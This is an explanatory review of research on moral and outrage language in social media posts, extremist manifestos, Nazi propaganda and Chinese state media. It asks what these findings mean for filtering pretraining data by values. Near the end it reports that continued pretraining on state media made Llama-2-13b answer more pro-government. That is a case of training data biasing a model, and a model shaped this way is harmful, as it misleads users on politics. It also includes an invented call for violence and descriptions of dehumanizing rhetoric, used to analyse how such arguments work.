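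People may feel less outrage than their posts suggest. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, and asked other people to judge that outrage from the tweets. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported. A language model trained on such posts also has only the text, so it could learn from writing that seems angrier than its authors were.

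### The dispute over moral contagion

Whether moral posts also spread further has been disputed for years. The argument began with Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, who analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from a moral dictionary and from an emotional one, and called a word moral-emotional if it was in both, as "hate" is. Then they estimated how the number of retweets changed with each additional word, adjusting for factors such as the writer's number of followers. If a tweet with no moral-emotional words gets *b* retweets on average, a similar tweet with *k* of them gets

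*b* × *r*<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *r* was 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change. That is about 20% more retweets per word, and the researchers named the effect moral contagion.

Words that were only in the moral dictionary made almost no difference to sharing, with ratios of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.04. A value filter that counts every moral word would therefore reward many words that do little to help a post spread. The most shared posts were also not always angry. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, in a period when most tweets on the subject were favorable. In tweets about climate change, the negative words were the ones associated with more sharing. For gun control and climate change, the effect of moral-emotional words was stronger among people on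 the writer's own political side than among opponents.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reanalyzed the 2017 data and got the same results. They then applied the method to six other collections, with 380,471 tweets in total. As an absurd comparison, they also tested whether the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet predicted how widely people shared it. Here are the ratios for each additional moral-emotional word and each additional letter:

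| Tweets about | Per moral-emotional word | Per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| The Mueller report | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| The 2016 US election | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| The Brexit result | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| The Women's March | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.89 |

Across six collections of tweets, moral-emotional words were associated with significantly more sharing in two and significantly less in one. A count of certain letters, including X, was associated with more sharing in four, and in five it predicted sharing better than a count of moral-emotional words alone. This may be partly because longer tweets contain more of every letter. The letter X doesn't persuade people to share, so a correlation with sharing isn't enough to show that moral-emotional words do.

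The result also depended on researchers' choices, such as which outliers to remove and what to adjust for. When Burton's team added the adjustments from the original study, the COVID-19 effect fell from 1.15 to 1.01. Some of the collections were poor tests, since the election tweets had all already received more than 1,000 retweets. The team argued that a correlation in a large set of tweets is weak evidence for moral contagion, because the same methods can make meaningless correlations look significant. They did not set out to disprove moral contagion, and noted that laboratory work seems to support it.

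Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 posts, using a preregistered analysis plan, and found a ratio of 1.15. The new topics included the Kavanaugh hearings, the death of George Floyd and masks during the pandemic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*. The researchers also pooled all the available data, 4.8 million posts from 27 studies by five labs. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the pooled ratio as 1.13 per word, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20. A university page about the paper gives a nearly identical 1.12, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.19.

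The association is therefore positive on average and probably smaller than the original estimate. At 1.13 per word, a post with four moral-emotional words would get about 63% more shares than one with none, compared with 107% more at 1.20. The interval describes the average, so a particular topic can still fall outside it, as #MeToo did. The effect also appeared when GPT-3.5 rated the posts, so it doesn't depend entirely on a word list.

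This evidence doesn't establish whether the words cause the sharing. Posts with moral-emotional words may differ in other ways, such as covering bigger news, and pooling many studies with the same weakness won't remove it. The letters X, Y and Z might also have an average ratio above 1 if somebody tested them on enough collections. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that randomly changed the wording of posts while keeping their subject and author the same.

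Recent work suggests that the size of the effect depends on the subject and on how researchers measure moral content. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-nano to rescore nine of the datasets from both sides of the dispute and found a significant positive effect in seven, with ratios as high as 3.73. These ratios look much larger than the earlier ones, but an LLM's label presumably covers a whole post, whereas a dictionary ratio gives the change for one word. The paper's dictionary figures for comparison also appear to cover moral-emotional words in some datasets and purely moral words in others. When tested against human labels, GPT-4.1-nano was only slightly better than the dictionaries at identifying moral tweets, with 72% accuracy against 68% to 70%.

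Li and colleagues studied 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters went with 34% more reposts when the subject was misconduct by frontline officials such as police officers. It went with only 4% more reposts for disputes about education policy, and 16% fewer for gender-based violence. The researchers suggest that people respond more strongly when they can blame an individual than when they blame a system, and that Chinese moderation restricts criticism of systems more. Because the effect varies so much by topic, the number of shares is a poor measure of how serious a wrong is.

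A value filter scores the text and not its popularity, so it could favor moral words even if moral contagion is false. Contagion matters more if it changes what people write, or if a developer treats likes and shares as a sign of quality.

### Words about the other side

Naming political opponents predicts sharing far better than moral-emotional language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words referring to liberals or conservatives, including politicians' names and terms such as "leftist" and "right-wing". Each word about the opposing side was associated with about 67% more sharing, compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. Words about the writer's own side did not significantly predict sharing.

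The effect was larger for members of Congress (99% per word) than for news outlets (41%), and did not differ significantly between left and right or between Facebook and Twitter. Each word about the other side also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions on Facebook. These results are also correlations, and Burton's objection applies to them, but the effect is much larger than the one in dispute and was positive in all eight datasets. General labels such as "leftist" had an even larger effect than the full list, so a few famous names do not explain the result.

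Many of these posts contain little moral language. One of the most shared conservative tweets told readers to watch Joe Biden's "latest brain freeze", and one of the most shared liberal posts announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. A filter that rewards moral words would give neither post a high score. It would favor self-righteous attacks that accuse opponents of cruelty or betrayal over attacks that mock them. A filter built to detect insults might also remove the mockery and leave the righteous accusations.

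### Campaign rhetoric on the left and right

Presidential candidates use moral language typical of their party. In *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks*, Hackenburg, Brady and Tsakiris analyzed all 139,412 tweets that 39 candidates posted during the 2016 and 2020 primaries. The candidates' moral words alone were enough to sort them into their parties. Democrats emphasized careful and just treatment of individuals, while Republicans emphasized loyalty to the group and respect for social hierarchies. Outsiders such as Trump could set themselves apart by using moral language unusual for their party.

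A rubric that rewards care and fairness would therefore tend to favor Democratic campaign tweets, and one that rewards loyalty and authority would tend to favor Republican ones. Developers could introduce either bias through their choice of which values to list, even if the rubric never mentions politics. Giving all five moral foundations equal weight might reduce the partisan bias, but the rubric would still favor campaign rhetoric from both parties over text that describes what their policies do.

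Studies differ on whether moral language spreads better for one political side. PsyPost's *Moral-emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* describes a study of political leaders' tweets from around that year, which found a larger effect for conservatives. Rathje and colleagues found no significant difference between left and right, but they were testing words about opponents, so their result doesn't contradict that study. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) reports that right-leaning Reddit users moralized more among allies, while left-leaning users' tone stayed steady. If that is right, the political leaning of the moral text in a corpus could depend on which forums the developer includes. None of these results suggests that either side's moral claims are more often true.

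### Evidence from video platforms

Most of this research uses text from Twitter, but newer studies have found that moral condemnation is popular in video too. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 397,897 YouTube videos that 23 major news channels in South Korea and the United States uploaded in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to estimate from each video's title and thumbnail how likely it was to fall into categories such as condemning somebody, praising somebody or showing suffering. Condemnation was the most likely category for 36% of the Korean videos and 26% of the American ones.

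In the United States, videos that condemned somebody got 1.9 times the views, 2.3 times the likes and 3 times the comments of videos that did not. In Korea the ratios were 1.04, 1.16 and 1.73. These are upper limits, because they compare videos the model was certain condemned somebody with videos it was certain did not. The study is also correlational, and the model was less reliable in English than in Korean. Still, in both countries the ratio was lowest for views, higher for likes and highest for comments, which take the most effort.

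Moral praise had the opposite result, with about 30% fewer views in the United States and about 40% fewer in Korea. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use popularity to find examples of good conduct, because a channel that reports on people who behaved well may get less attention than one that denounces people who behaved badly, even if its reporting is just as good.

Political posts can also score as moral when their subject is mostly money. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2025) used the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary to score the captions of more than three million TikTok and Instagram posts from the 2024 US election campaign. On TikTok, posts about cryptocurrency had the highest loyalty score of any topic, above abortion and immigration. Yuan and Chang interpret this as real moralization, with cryptocurrency owners seeing themselves as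 a group and regulation as government overreach. The score could also be partly an artifact, since the dictionary gives moral weight to many ordinary words. In either case, a filter that used the dictionary could wrongly count enthusiasm for cryptocurrency as loyalty.

Posts about the economy were the most common on both TikTok and Instagram. They also got the most views on Instagram, but on TikTok the biggest peaks in views were for anti-abortion and immigration posts. So a developer who collected the most viewed posts would get a different set of moral subjects depending on the platform.

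### Hateful replies and the missing thread

Posts with moral words can also attract hateful replies. For *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) collected 691,234 tweets that US politicians, television journalists and activists posted in 2021, along with about 35.5 million replies. They counted the moral words in each tweet and used a classifier to identify hateful replies. Each additional moral word was associated with 11% higher odds of a hateful reply for politicians, 15% for journalists and 16% for activists. For each additional moral-emotional word, the odds were 9%, 14% and 21% higher, respectively.

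These are increases in the odds, and on average only 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet were hateful. One additional moral word would raise that to about 3.6%. Solovev and Pröllochs also tested the letters X, Y and Z as a predictor and found almost no effect, so their result passes the test that the moral contagion finding had trouble with.

Their hate classifier is a weaker point. Its balanced accuracy was 0.70, and guessing would give 0.50. Part of the association could come from labeling errors if the classifier tended to mistake moral condemnation for hate and people tended to use moral words when replying to moral posts. Even if the association is entirely real, it does not make the original writer responsible for the hate. The activists in the study campaigned for the climate, animals and LGBTQ people, and the researchers suggest that these subjects were especially likely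 to provoke hate from right-wing groups. The researchers explicitly do not advise people to avoid moral language.

A filter that treats each post as a separate document can't tell what a reply refers to. "Disgusting. You should be ashamed" could be a rebuke to somebody who has just posted a racist joke, or an insult to a woman who has posted a photo of her wedding. Without the rest of the thread, the filter would probably score the reply by its vocabulary.

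A different error can occur if the filter scores a whole thread at once. An opening post of 80 words and ten short replies would fit within one of the 512-token chunks that some developers use, so the entire exchange would get a single score. A well-meant appeal for decency at the top could then bring the insults below it into the corpus. The insults might even raise the score, since hateful text often contains moral words, as *The (moral) language of hate* reports for posts on the platform Gab. A single score would also count vile replies against a thoughtful post. The best solution is probably to show the scorer the thread for context but have it score each post separately, although this takes more compute.

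### From a feed to a training corpus

A post can spread to millions of people without becoming training data. Sharing mostly shows the same text to more people, and a developer who removes duplicates would keep only one copy. The effect on pretraining depends on how many different outraged posts people have put on pages or in files that the developer collects. Nobody appears to have counted these posts, but they could plausibly get there in several ways.

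Posts on the large platforms can't always be copied freely. Burton and colleagues collected two sets of tweets themselves but could publish only the identification numbers because of Twitter's restrictions. Rathje and colleagues withheld the text of individual posts for privacy reasons. But other people had already uploaded Burton's other four collections to open data repositories. Anyone, including a developer, can download such files, although a crawler that gathers only web pages might miss them.

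Forums are a more direct route, because the discussion is the content of the page. *Rising Moralization in Social Media Discourse* uses 2.1 billion Reddit comments, so researchers can obtain forum text in enormous amounts, and it finds that this text has become more moralized. A developer who includes forums would get outraged text that never went viral, along with a great deal of conversation that isn't about morality.

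Popular posts may be more likely to enter training data because other people quote them. The article by Rathje and colleagues reprints eight of the most shared posts in its data, so a model trained on open scientific papers may also be trained on those posts. Journalists embed posts in news stories too, and probably prefer ones that have attracted a lot of attention. The surrounding article might explain that a claim was false or report on the reaction to it, but if the developer splits the page into chunks, the post could be separated from the explanation.

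Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions. They see online outrage as a way to enforce social norms, and found that commenters who used their real names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. So a developer could not get rid of aggressive comments just by leaving out anonymous ones. Petition pages may also score well on a value filter, because a petition usually combines a moral complaint with a demand. News sites also contribute their own headlines, and condemnation is probably common in those, judging by the YouTube results.

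Some outraged posts probably reach pretraining corpora by these routes, but a developer can't tell from this how many do or whether a filter would favor them. To find out, the developer could draw one random sample from the whole corpus and another from the documents the filter scores highest, then record how much of each came from forums, comments and quoted posts.

### When outrage is justified

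Removing all outrage from the data would be a mistake, because outrage is often a reasonable response to injustice. Brady and McLoughlin's team notes that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoing, encourages cooperation and helps start collective action. Park and colleagues also say it helps hold institutions accountable, and want platforms to reduce excessive outrage without losing this benefit. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, a philosophical study, argues that indignation reveals a person's moral commitments and so helps people form and keep social bonds. It also acknowledges that indignation often seems self-important or naive to others.

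Social conditions may also give people more to be outraged about. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024) suggests that people in unequal societies may moralize to restore a sense of order and control. But if the inequality is unjust, some of that moral language could be accurate.

The experiments support the idea that people write outraged posts partly for the likes, but in real tweet histories a doubling of feedback was associated with only 2% to 3% more outrage. That effect is too small to justify dismissing most outrage as a performance, and people who enjoy the likes can still be right.

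Judging whether outrage is justified is harder, because that depends on facts that may not be in the post. Two of the episodes in Brady and McLoughlin's labeled tweets show this. In one, United Airlines had a passenger forcibly removed from a plane. Footage showed him being injured, and people were angry about something that had happened. In the other, a video appeared to show high school students harassing a Native American man in Washington. Later footage suggested that the encounter was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. Angry tweets about either event could use the same words, so an LLM judge that saw only the tweets could not tell which anger was better founded.

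So a filter should not treat outrage as evidence of either good or bad values. It would do better to look at what else is in the post. One outraged post might read, "He was handcuffed when the guard broke his arm. The video is on the court's website. Ask the county why he still has a job." Its writer describes what happened, tells readers where they can check it, and asks for something proportionate. Another post, perhaps about the same guard, might read, "Monsters, all of them. Shame on anyone who defends this." It has more moral words in less than half the length, but it contains nothing that a reader could check or act on.

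## Extremist manifestos and state propaganda

People who post in outrage usually just condemn somebody. Extremists who write manifestos in support of violence also argue that readers have a duty to act, and governments have used similar arguments to justify mass murder. Almost every step in these arguments requires moral language.

### How a call for violence works as a moral argument

Many people who commit violence believe that they are doing the right thing. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, propose that an attacker intends to make a relationship what he thinks it ought to be. For example, a man who beats his brother for disgracing the family may believe he is restoring its honor. Fiske and Rai call this virtuous violence theory, where "virtuous" describes only the attacker's view of the act. They apply the theory to most violence,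 but add in a later chapter, *The prevailing wisdom*, that people usually have several motives at once, some of which push against violence.

If the theory is right, it would explain why extremists put so much effort into justifying themselves. *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing* (Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues, 2021) lists five kinds of extremist narrative from earlier work. Writers describe a grievance against another group, support it with examples from history, glorify acts against the system, defend violence as necessary or as self-defense, and appeal to religion or morality. Extremist writers also tend to use military vocabulary and to use "we" and "they" more than other writers do.

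Most extremist manifestos and state propaganda fit an argument with four parts: a wronged in-group, a guilty out-group, a threatened sacred good and a duty to act. But people with a legitimate complaint often argue the same way, as these two invented cases illustrate.

| Part of the argument | Call for violence | Lawful campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Wronged in-group | Our people, robbed and humiliated for generations | Forty families whose wells contain solvent |
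| Guilty out-group | Everybody of a certain religion, including children | The factory owners who hid the test results |
| Threatened sacred good | The purity of the nation, soon to be lost forever | The health of our children |
| Duty to act | Attack them now, because only traitors hesitate | Come to the hearing on Thursday and bring your water bills |

Each part of the call for violence makes the next easier to accept. If the reader's own people have suffered a great wrong, an attack looks like repayment. If an entire religion is guilty, nobody has to ask what a particular victim did. If something sacred is about to disappear, there is no time to negotiate and no acceptable compromise, so doing nothing begins to seem like betrayal. *The (moral) language of hate* reviews earlier research suggesting that moralizing a belief can make it more absolute and less open to reason, which helps a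 writer who wants readers to overcome their reluctance to hurt people.

Both columns moralize, but the campaigners differ in much the same way as the writer of the more careful post about the guard. A laboratory can check their claim, their demand is proportionate, and they blame people only for what those people did.

Comparisons of extremist texts suggest that writers with opposed beliefs can sound alike. *Two Sides of the Same Coin?* compares just over a million words from eight extreme-right websites with just over a million from the online magazines of four violent jihadi groups. The two sides expressed the same level of certainty. That matters for training because certainty was one of the features that shifted the model's stance in Brazilek and Dunn's experiment.

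Hopp used 810 election manifestos, in four languages, to investigate whether findings about politicians' moral language conflict partly because researchers measure it differently. Earlier work on German manifestos by Rehbein and colleagues had cast doubt on the dictionaries. If measures of moral language disagree about ordinary party platforms, a developer shouldn't trust any single one to sort extremist documents.

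### Moral language in Nazi texts

*The (moral) language of hate*, by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements of moral language in hateful text. They hypothesized that hate and moral language occur together, and tested this on three kinds of material.

The first study used English translations of 264 Nazi speeches and articles from 1933 to 1945, along with *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's political manifesto. A word search of the roughly 50,000 sentences in these texts found 5,939 that mention only Germans and 3,331 that mention only Jews. The researchers then used word vectors to score how close each sentence was to the Moral Foundations Dictionary's words for each of the five foundations, combining virtues and vices.

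Sentences about Germans were closer to authority, fairness and loyalty than sentences about Jews, by 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16 standard deviations. Sentences about Jews were closer to purity, by 0.11 standard deviations, and further from care, by 0.23. These differences are small. Even for authority, where the gap is largest, a randomly chosen sentence about Germans would score higher than one about Jews only about 57% of the time, if scores are roughly normally distributed.

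Kennedy and colleagues had expected loyalty and authority, as well as purity, to be associated with Jews, but had not expected fairness to be associated with Germans. They suggest that propagandists used the language of fairness to present Germany as the victim of injustice after the First World War, so that violence against the supposed culprits would seem justified. This matches the wronged in-group in the four-part argument. The highest-scoring sentences about purity and Jews compared Jews to animals or accused them of moral and spiritual failings.

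The researchers also scored the King James Bible and Wikipedia articles on subjects related to the Nazi texts, such as Germans, Jews and the Holocaust. The Bible generally scored higher than the Nazi texts, while the Wikipedia sentences scored lower on all five foundations. A developer who ranked documents by these scores would therefore put Nazi propaganda above encyclopedia articles about the Holocaust.

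Trained coders labeled the moral content of 1,000 passages, and their labels correlated significantly with the scores for every foundation. But the scores were never meant to measure goodness, and some of the top-scoring sentences show how little they reveal about a writer's values. One sentence with a high fairness score was a claim that order and justice increase wherever "Aryan peoples" rule. Another was a call for legal guarantees against discrimination toward Jews, apparently quoted from someone whose views the propagandist opposed.

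### Slurs in 25 languages

For the second study, Kennedy and colleagues took slurs from Weaponized Word, a database of hateful terms, and kept the 25 languages with at least ten usable entries. They used a translation service to put four words for each of five moral vices, such as betrayal and degradation, into each language. They then measured how close the slurs were to these words, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many pretraining corpora draw on.

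The article is inconsistent about the main result. One sentence in the results section gives purity as the moral foundation closest to slurs, but the abstract, the discussion and a breakdown by target all point to loyalty. In the breakdown, slurs about ethnicity, nationality, religion and sexual orientation were all closer to loyalty than to purity. Because the word lists contain only vices, "loyalty" here means words for disloyalty. So slurs seem to occur in similar contexts to accusations of betrayal, as one might expect if writers use both to mark people as outsiders.

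The pattern also varied by language. For example, slurs were closest to fairness words in Finnish, Hindi and Korean, and to authority words in Japanese and Swedish. Some of this variation could be noise, since certain languages had few slurs to measure, and the researchers warn that text analysis without native speakers can miss nuances. The study shows only that the words appear in similar contexts. A web page reporting on a racist attack could use a slur near a word like "traitor", and so could a racist page.

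### Dehumanizing posts on Gab

The third study used Gab, a social network with many far-right users and little moderation. At least three annotators labeled each of 27,655 posts for the five moral vices and for two kinds of hateful rhetoric: degrading a group of people and calling for violence against it. Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on a much larger collection. This collection has 5.9 million posts according to the article's overview, but the main analysis covers 4.2 million posts from 59,544 users. It excludes people who posted very little or so much that they might be bots.

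The researchers then estimated how the odds of each kind of hateful rhetoric changed when a post contained a given vice, adjusting for the other vices and for differences between users. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

| Moral vice in the post | Odds of degrading a group | Odds of a call for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (care) | × 3.3 | × 53.4 |
| Cheating (fairness) | × 2.4 | × 0.5 |
| Betrayal (loyalty) | × 3.7 | × 4.1 |
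| Subversion (authority) | × 1.2 | × 0.6 |
| Degradation (purity) | × 14.1 | × 1.4 |

Posts about violations of purity thus had 14 times the odds of degrading a group, though the probability rises by a smaller factor. For a typical user, the model's estimates imply that about 3% of posts with none of the five vices degrade a group, compared with 33% of posts that contain only a purity violation. Calls for violence are much rarer. Their estimated share rises from about 0.1% of posts with none of the vices to 4.5% of posts that contain only the vice of harm.

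Both links probably arise partly because the categories overlap. If somebody calls an ethnic group filthy, an annotator could reasonably label the post as both a purity violation and degrading. Kennedy and colleagues make a similar point about violence, since a call to hurt people usually includes an endorsement of harm. The classifiers don't seem to have created the links, because the human labels alone gave odds ratios of 14.6 and 70.5.

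All three studies are observational, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about causes. The Gab analysis also covers only words for vices, so it doesn't show that posts with words like "pious" or "sacred" are more likely to be hateful. A developer who wanted good values might give these words the most weight. The findings are a bigger problem for a filter that treats "filthy" and "pious" as equal signs of concern for purity, since it would directly reward dehumanizing insults.

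### How Nazi propagandists wrote about Jewish minds

Moral words can become more common in propaganda while its writers pay less attention to what their victims feel. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) tested two ideas about how people come to accept mass killing. One is that people stop seeing the victims as able to think and feel, and so stop caring about them. The other is that people still see the victims as having minds, but evil ones.

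*Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, a study of people in the United States, provides some evidence for the second idea. Some participants' explanations for their ratings fit virtuous violence, meaning that they thought immigrants deserved to suffer. These participants rated illegal immigrants as more human than did those who explained their ratings by dislike or by calling immigrants less than human. People can evidently see others as fully human and still want to hurt them.

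Landry and colleagues used the same archive of translated Nazi propaganda as Kennedy's team, so the two studies are not independent. They extracted every passage about Jews from 140 pieces published between November 1927 and April 1945, about 57,000 words in total. They counted words from a list of 326 terms for mental states, some related to experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and joy) and others to agency (the capacity to think and plan).

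To see how the counts changed over time, they fitted the model

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*t* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*A*<sub>*t*</sub> + *e*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of mental-state words in month *t*. *E*<sub>*t*</sub> is 0 before July 1941, when by the researchers' dating the Holocaust began, and 1 from then on. *A*<sub>*t*</sub> counts the months since that date, and *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is random variation. So *b*<sub>1</sub> is the trend before the Holocaust, *b*<sub>2</sub> is the jump when it began, and *b*<sub>3</sub> is the change in trend afterward.

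In Nazi propaganda before July 1941, words for Jews' experience became less common, while words for their agency stayed roughly level. Both kinds of word became more common in passages that were not about Jews, so the decline doesn't reflect a general change in style. Over the same period, words about purity, health and death increased in the passages about Jews, which fits the Nazi practice of describing Jews as a disease in the nation's body. After the Holocaust began, words for Jews' agency increased sharply, especially words for planning and malice.

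A dictionary-based filter would have scored the later prewar propaganda higher for purity because it contained more purity words. A filter that rewarded any attention to people's minds would have a similar problem after 1941, when propagandists attributed more planning to Jews to portray them as a threat. A filter might work better if it checked whether the writer acknowledges that the people being condemned can suffer, although a writer who enjoys their suffering would acknowledge that too.

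Landry and colleagues rightly call their results suggestive. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, and the gaps were larger before the Holocaust than after it began. The archive is not a representative sample of Nazi propaganda, and one person extracted all the passages. Several effects were small, and the researchers ran many tests without adjusting for the chance that some would be significant by luck.

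### Groups that share a moral outlook

Hateful speech may also depend on how closely people's moral concerns match those of the people around them. In *Morally Homogeneous Networks and Radicalism*, Atari, Davani and colleagues (2021) ran classifiers for moral content and hate speech on about 25 million Gab posts. They described each user by ten numbers, the average presence of each moral foundation's virtue and vice in that user's posts, and grouped users into clusters according to who followed whom. The closer a user's ten numbers were to the cluster's average, the higher that user's moral convergence.

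After adjusting for how much each person posted, Atari and colleagues found that one standard deviation more convergence was associated with a 30% higher rate of hateful posts. When they split the moral foundations into two groups, similarity in loyalty, authority and purity was associated with a 33% higher rate, while similarity in care and fairness had no significant association.

The same approach gave a much larger ratio, 3.94, in a Reddit forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. That figure needs more caution because it may partly reflect how often people comment. Frequent commenters have less noisy averages, which tend to lie closer to the forum's average, and they have more chances to write something hateful. The article mentions an adjustment for the number of posts in its main description of the Gab analysis, but not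 in that of the forum analysis. The hate classifier also made many errors. In tests on Gab, annotators judged only 51% of the posts it flagged to be hateful.

Three experiments with 1,431 people in the United States tested whether believing that others share their moral views makes people more willing to take radical action. In the first two, participants chose the moral concern that mattered most to them, and the researchers told them whether members of a Facebook group shared it. Those who heard that the group shared their concern were slightly more willing to take radical action for it than those who heard that it did not. In the third, participants heard that either most or few Americans shared their views, which were moral for some participants and nonmoral for others. Those who believed that most Americans shared their moral views scored 2.29 out of 5 for radical intentions, compared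 with 2.06 for those who believed that few did, but this difference was not quite significant on its own. Agreement about nonmoral interests had no such effect.

In USC's *Hate speech on social media is fueled by users' shared moral concerns* (2021), lead author Mohammad Atari says that radicalized people can feel a "sacred duty" to respond to what others are doing wrong. The experiments support a modest version of this claim, that moral agreement makes people slightly more willing to consider extreme action. They measured what people said they would do, and most answers still fell on the "disagree" side of the scale.

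This finding doesn't concern moral density, since a user who hardly ever mentions morality could be typical of a cluster in which nobody else does either. But it does raise a question about value filters that aim at a single target profile, like the one Zhang and colleagues propose, because such a filter would deliberately make the selected text more morally uniform. It is unknown whether this would affect a language model at all, since a model doesn't belong to a group or feel loyalty to one as the participants might have.

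### Why moral language does not identify extremists

*Detecting Extreme Ideologies in Shifting Landscapes* (Ram, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence against using moral language as a warning sign of extremism, even if such language is common in extremist writing. The study covered five collections of social media posts from Australia and the United States, including discussions of an Australian election, bushfires and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It sorted users by political leaning, mainly by labelling people who shared news sites with a known slant and then extending those labels to people who posted similar things.

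Ram and colleagues concluded that moral language does not sufficiently separate extremists from moderates. It also did poorly at separating left from right. Moral foundations theory predicts that the left will emphasize care and fairness, and the right loyalty, authority and purity, but only 46 of their 100 tests supported these predictions. Moral words were much better at separating presidential candidates by party in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, perhaps because candidates choose their words more carefully than ordinary users do.

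Grievance language was a better signal. Ram and colleagues used other researchers' threat-assessment dictionary, which has categories such as violence, fixation and paranoia. In the election posts, far-right users differed from the other groups in every category and generally used more of this language. The exceptions included words about honor and God, which far-right users used less often. In those posts, a filter that treated talk of honor or God as a sign of extremism would have penalized the other groups more often than far-right users.

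This evidence is limited because Ram and colleagues looked for extremists only on the far right, and their labels were uncertain. In a test with users whom an expert had identified, their best detector ranked a far-right user above another user about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inaccurate labels make groups look more alike than they are, so moral language could be a somewhat better marker than it appeared. Still, a difference in grievance language showed up with the same labels.

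The result is compatible with Kennedy and colleagues' finding because the two teams made different comparisons. Kennedy's team found more moral language in Nazi propaganda than in Wikipedia, where editors try to write neutrally. Ram's team compared extremists with other people arguing about politics. Moderates also moralize, as they did in the parliamentary debates in *The Moralization Corpus*. Moral language may therefore help distinguish political argument from encyclopedic writing, but it may do little to distinguish dangerous political arguments from ordinary ones.

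Suppose that 1 in 1,000 political documents calls for violence, and that moral density is high in 60% of these documents and in 50% of the rest. These numbers are invented. Among the documents with high moral density, the share that calls for violence would then be

(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, barely more than the 0.1% in political documents overall. A developer who removed everything with high moral density would lose half of the harmless political writing and still keep 40% of the calls for violence.

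Counting moral words helps to find good judgment only if documents that show good judgment have high counts more often than documents that don't. If manifestos, party speeches and pleas for mercy all contain many moral words, a high count mostly indicates that somebody is arguing about right and wrong. Counting grievance words instead would not solve the problem, because people with legitimate grievances, such as those whose wells have been poisoned, use these words too.

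### State media in training data

Toxicity filters can remove much openly violent text, which gives developers some protection against violent manifestos. State propaganda is harder to filter out because governments produce it in enormous quantities and most of it reads like ordinary news.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, measured how much Chinese state media appears in CulturaX, an open collection of web text. They compared each of the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with two sets of known state material: news articles that the state had scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Chinese Communist Party.

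Their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. A program splits each document into words and lists every run of five consecutive words. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the document's list and that of each state source, and counts a match if the highest value is at least 0.2. If two texts each contain 100 different runs, and each run occurs once, they need to share 20 of them:

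20 / √(100 × 100) = 0.2.

The method detects shared wording but not approval, so a matching page can be an exact copy, an article that borrows several paragraphs, or a critic's page that quotes the original at length.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was much higher on political subjects, reaching 24% for documents with keywords about the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. The overall share is about 41 times that of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers counted state text wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own domain. Even so, training a model on this corpus without further filtering exposes it to a great deal of official wording about Chinese politics.

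Companies rarely disclose what they train commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them as expected. The rate equaled or exceeded that for phrases from general web text, which suggests that the training data included the state material.

To test whether state media can change a model, the researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model, on state media documents. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese. The effects in other languages were smaller, and the largest of these were in languages with similar writing systems. This experiment gives the best evidence of a causal effect. But the extra documents were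 all of one kind and came at the end of training, so the same number scattered through a huge corpus would probably have less effect.

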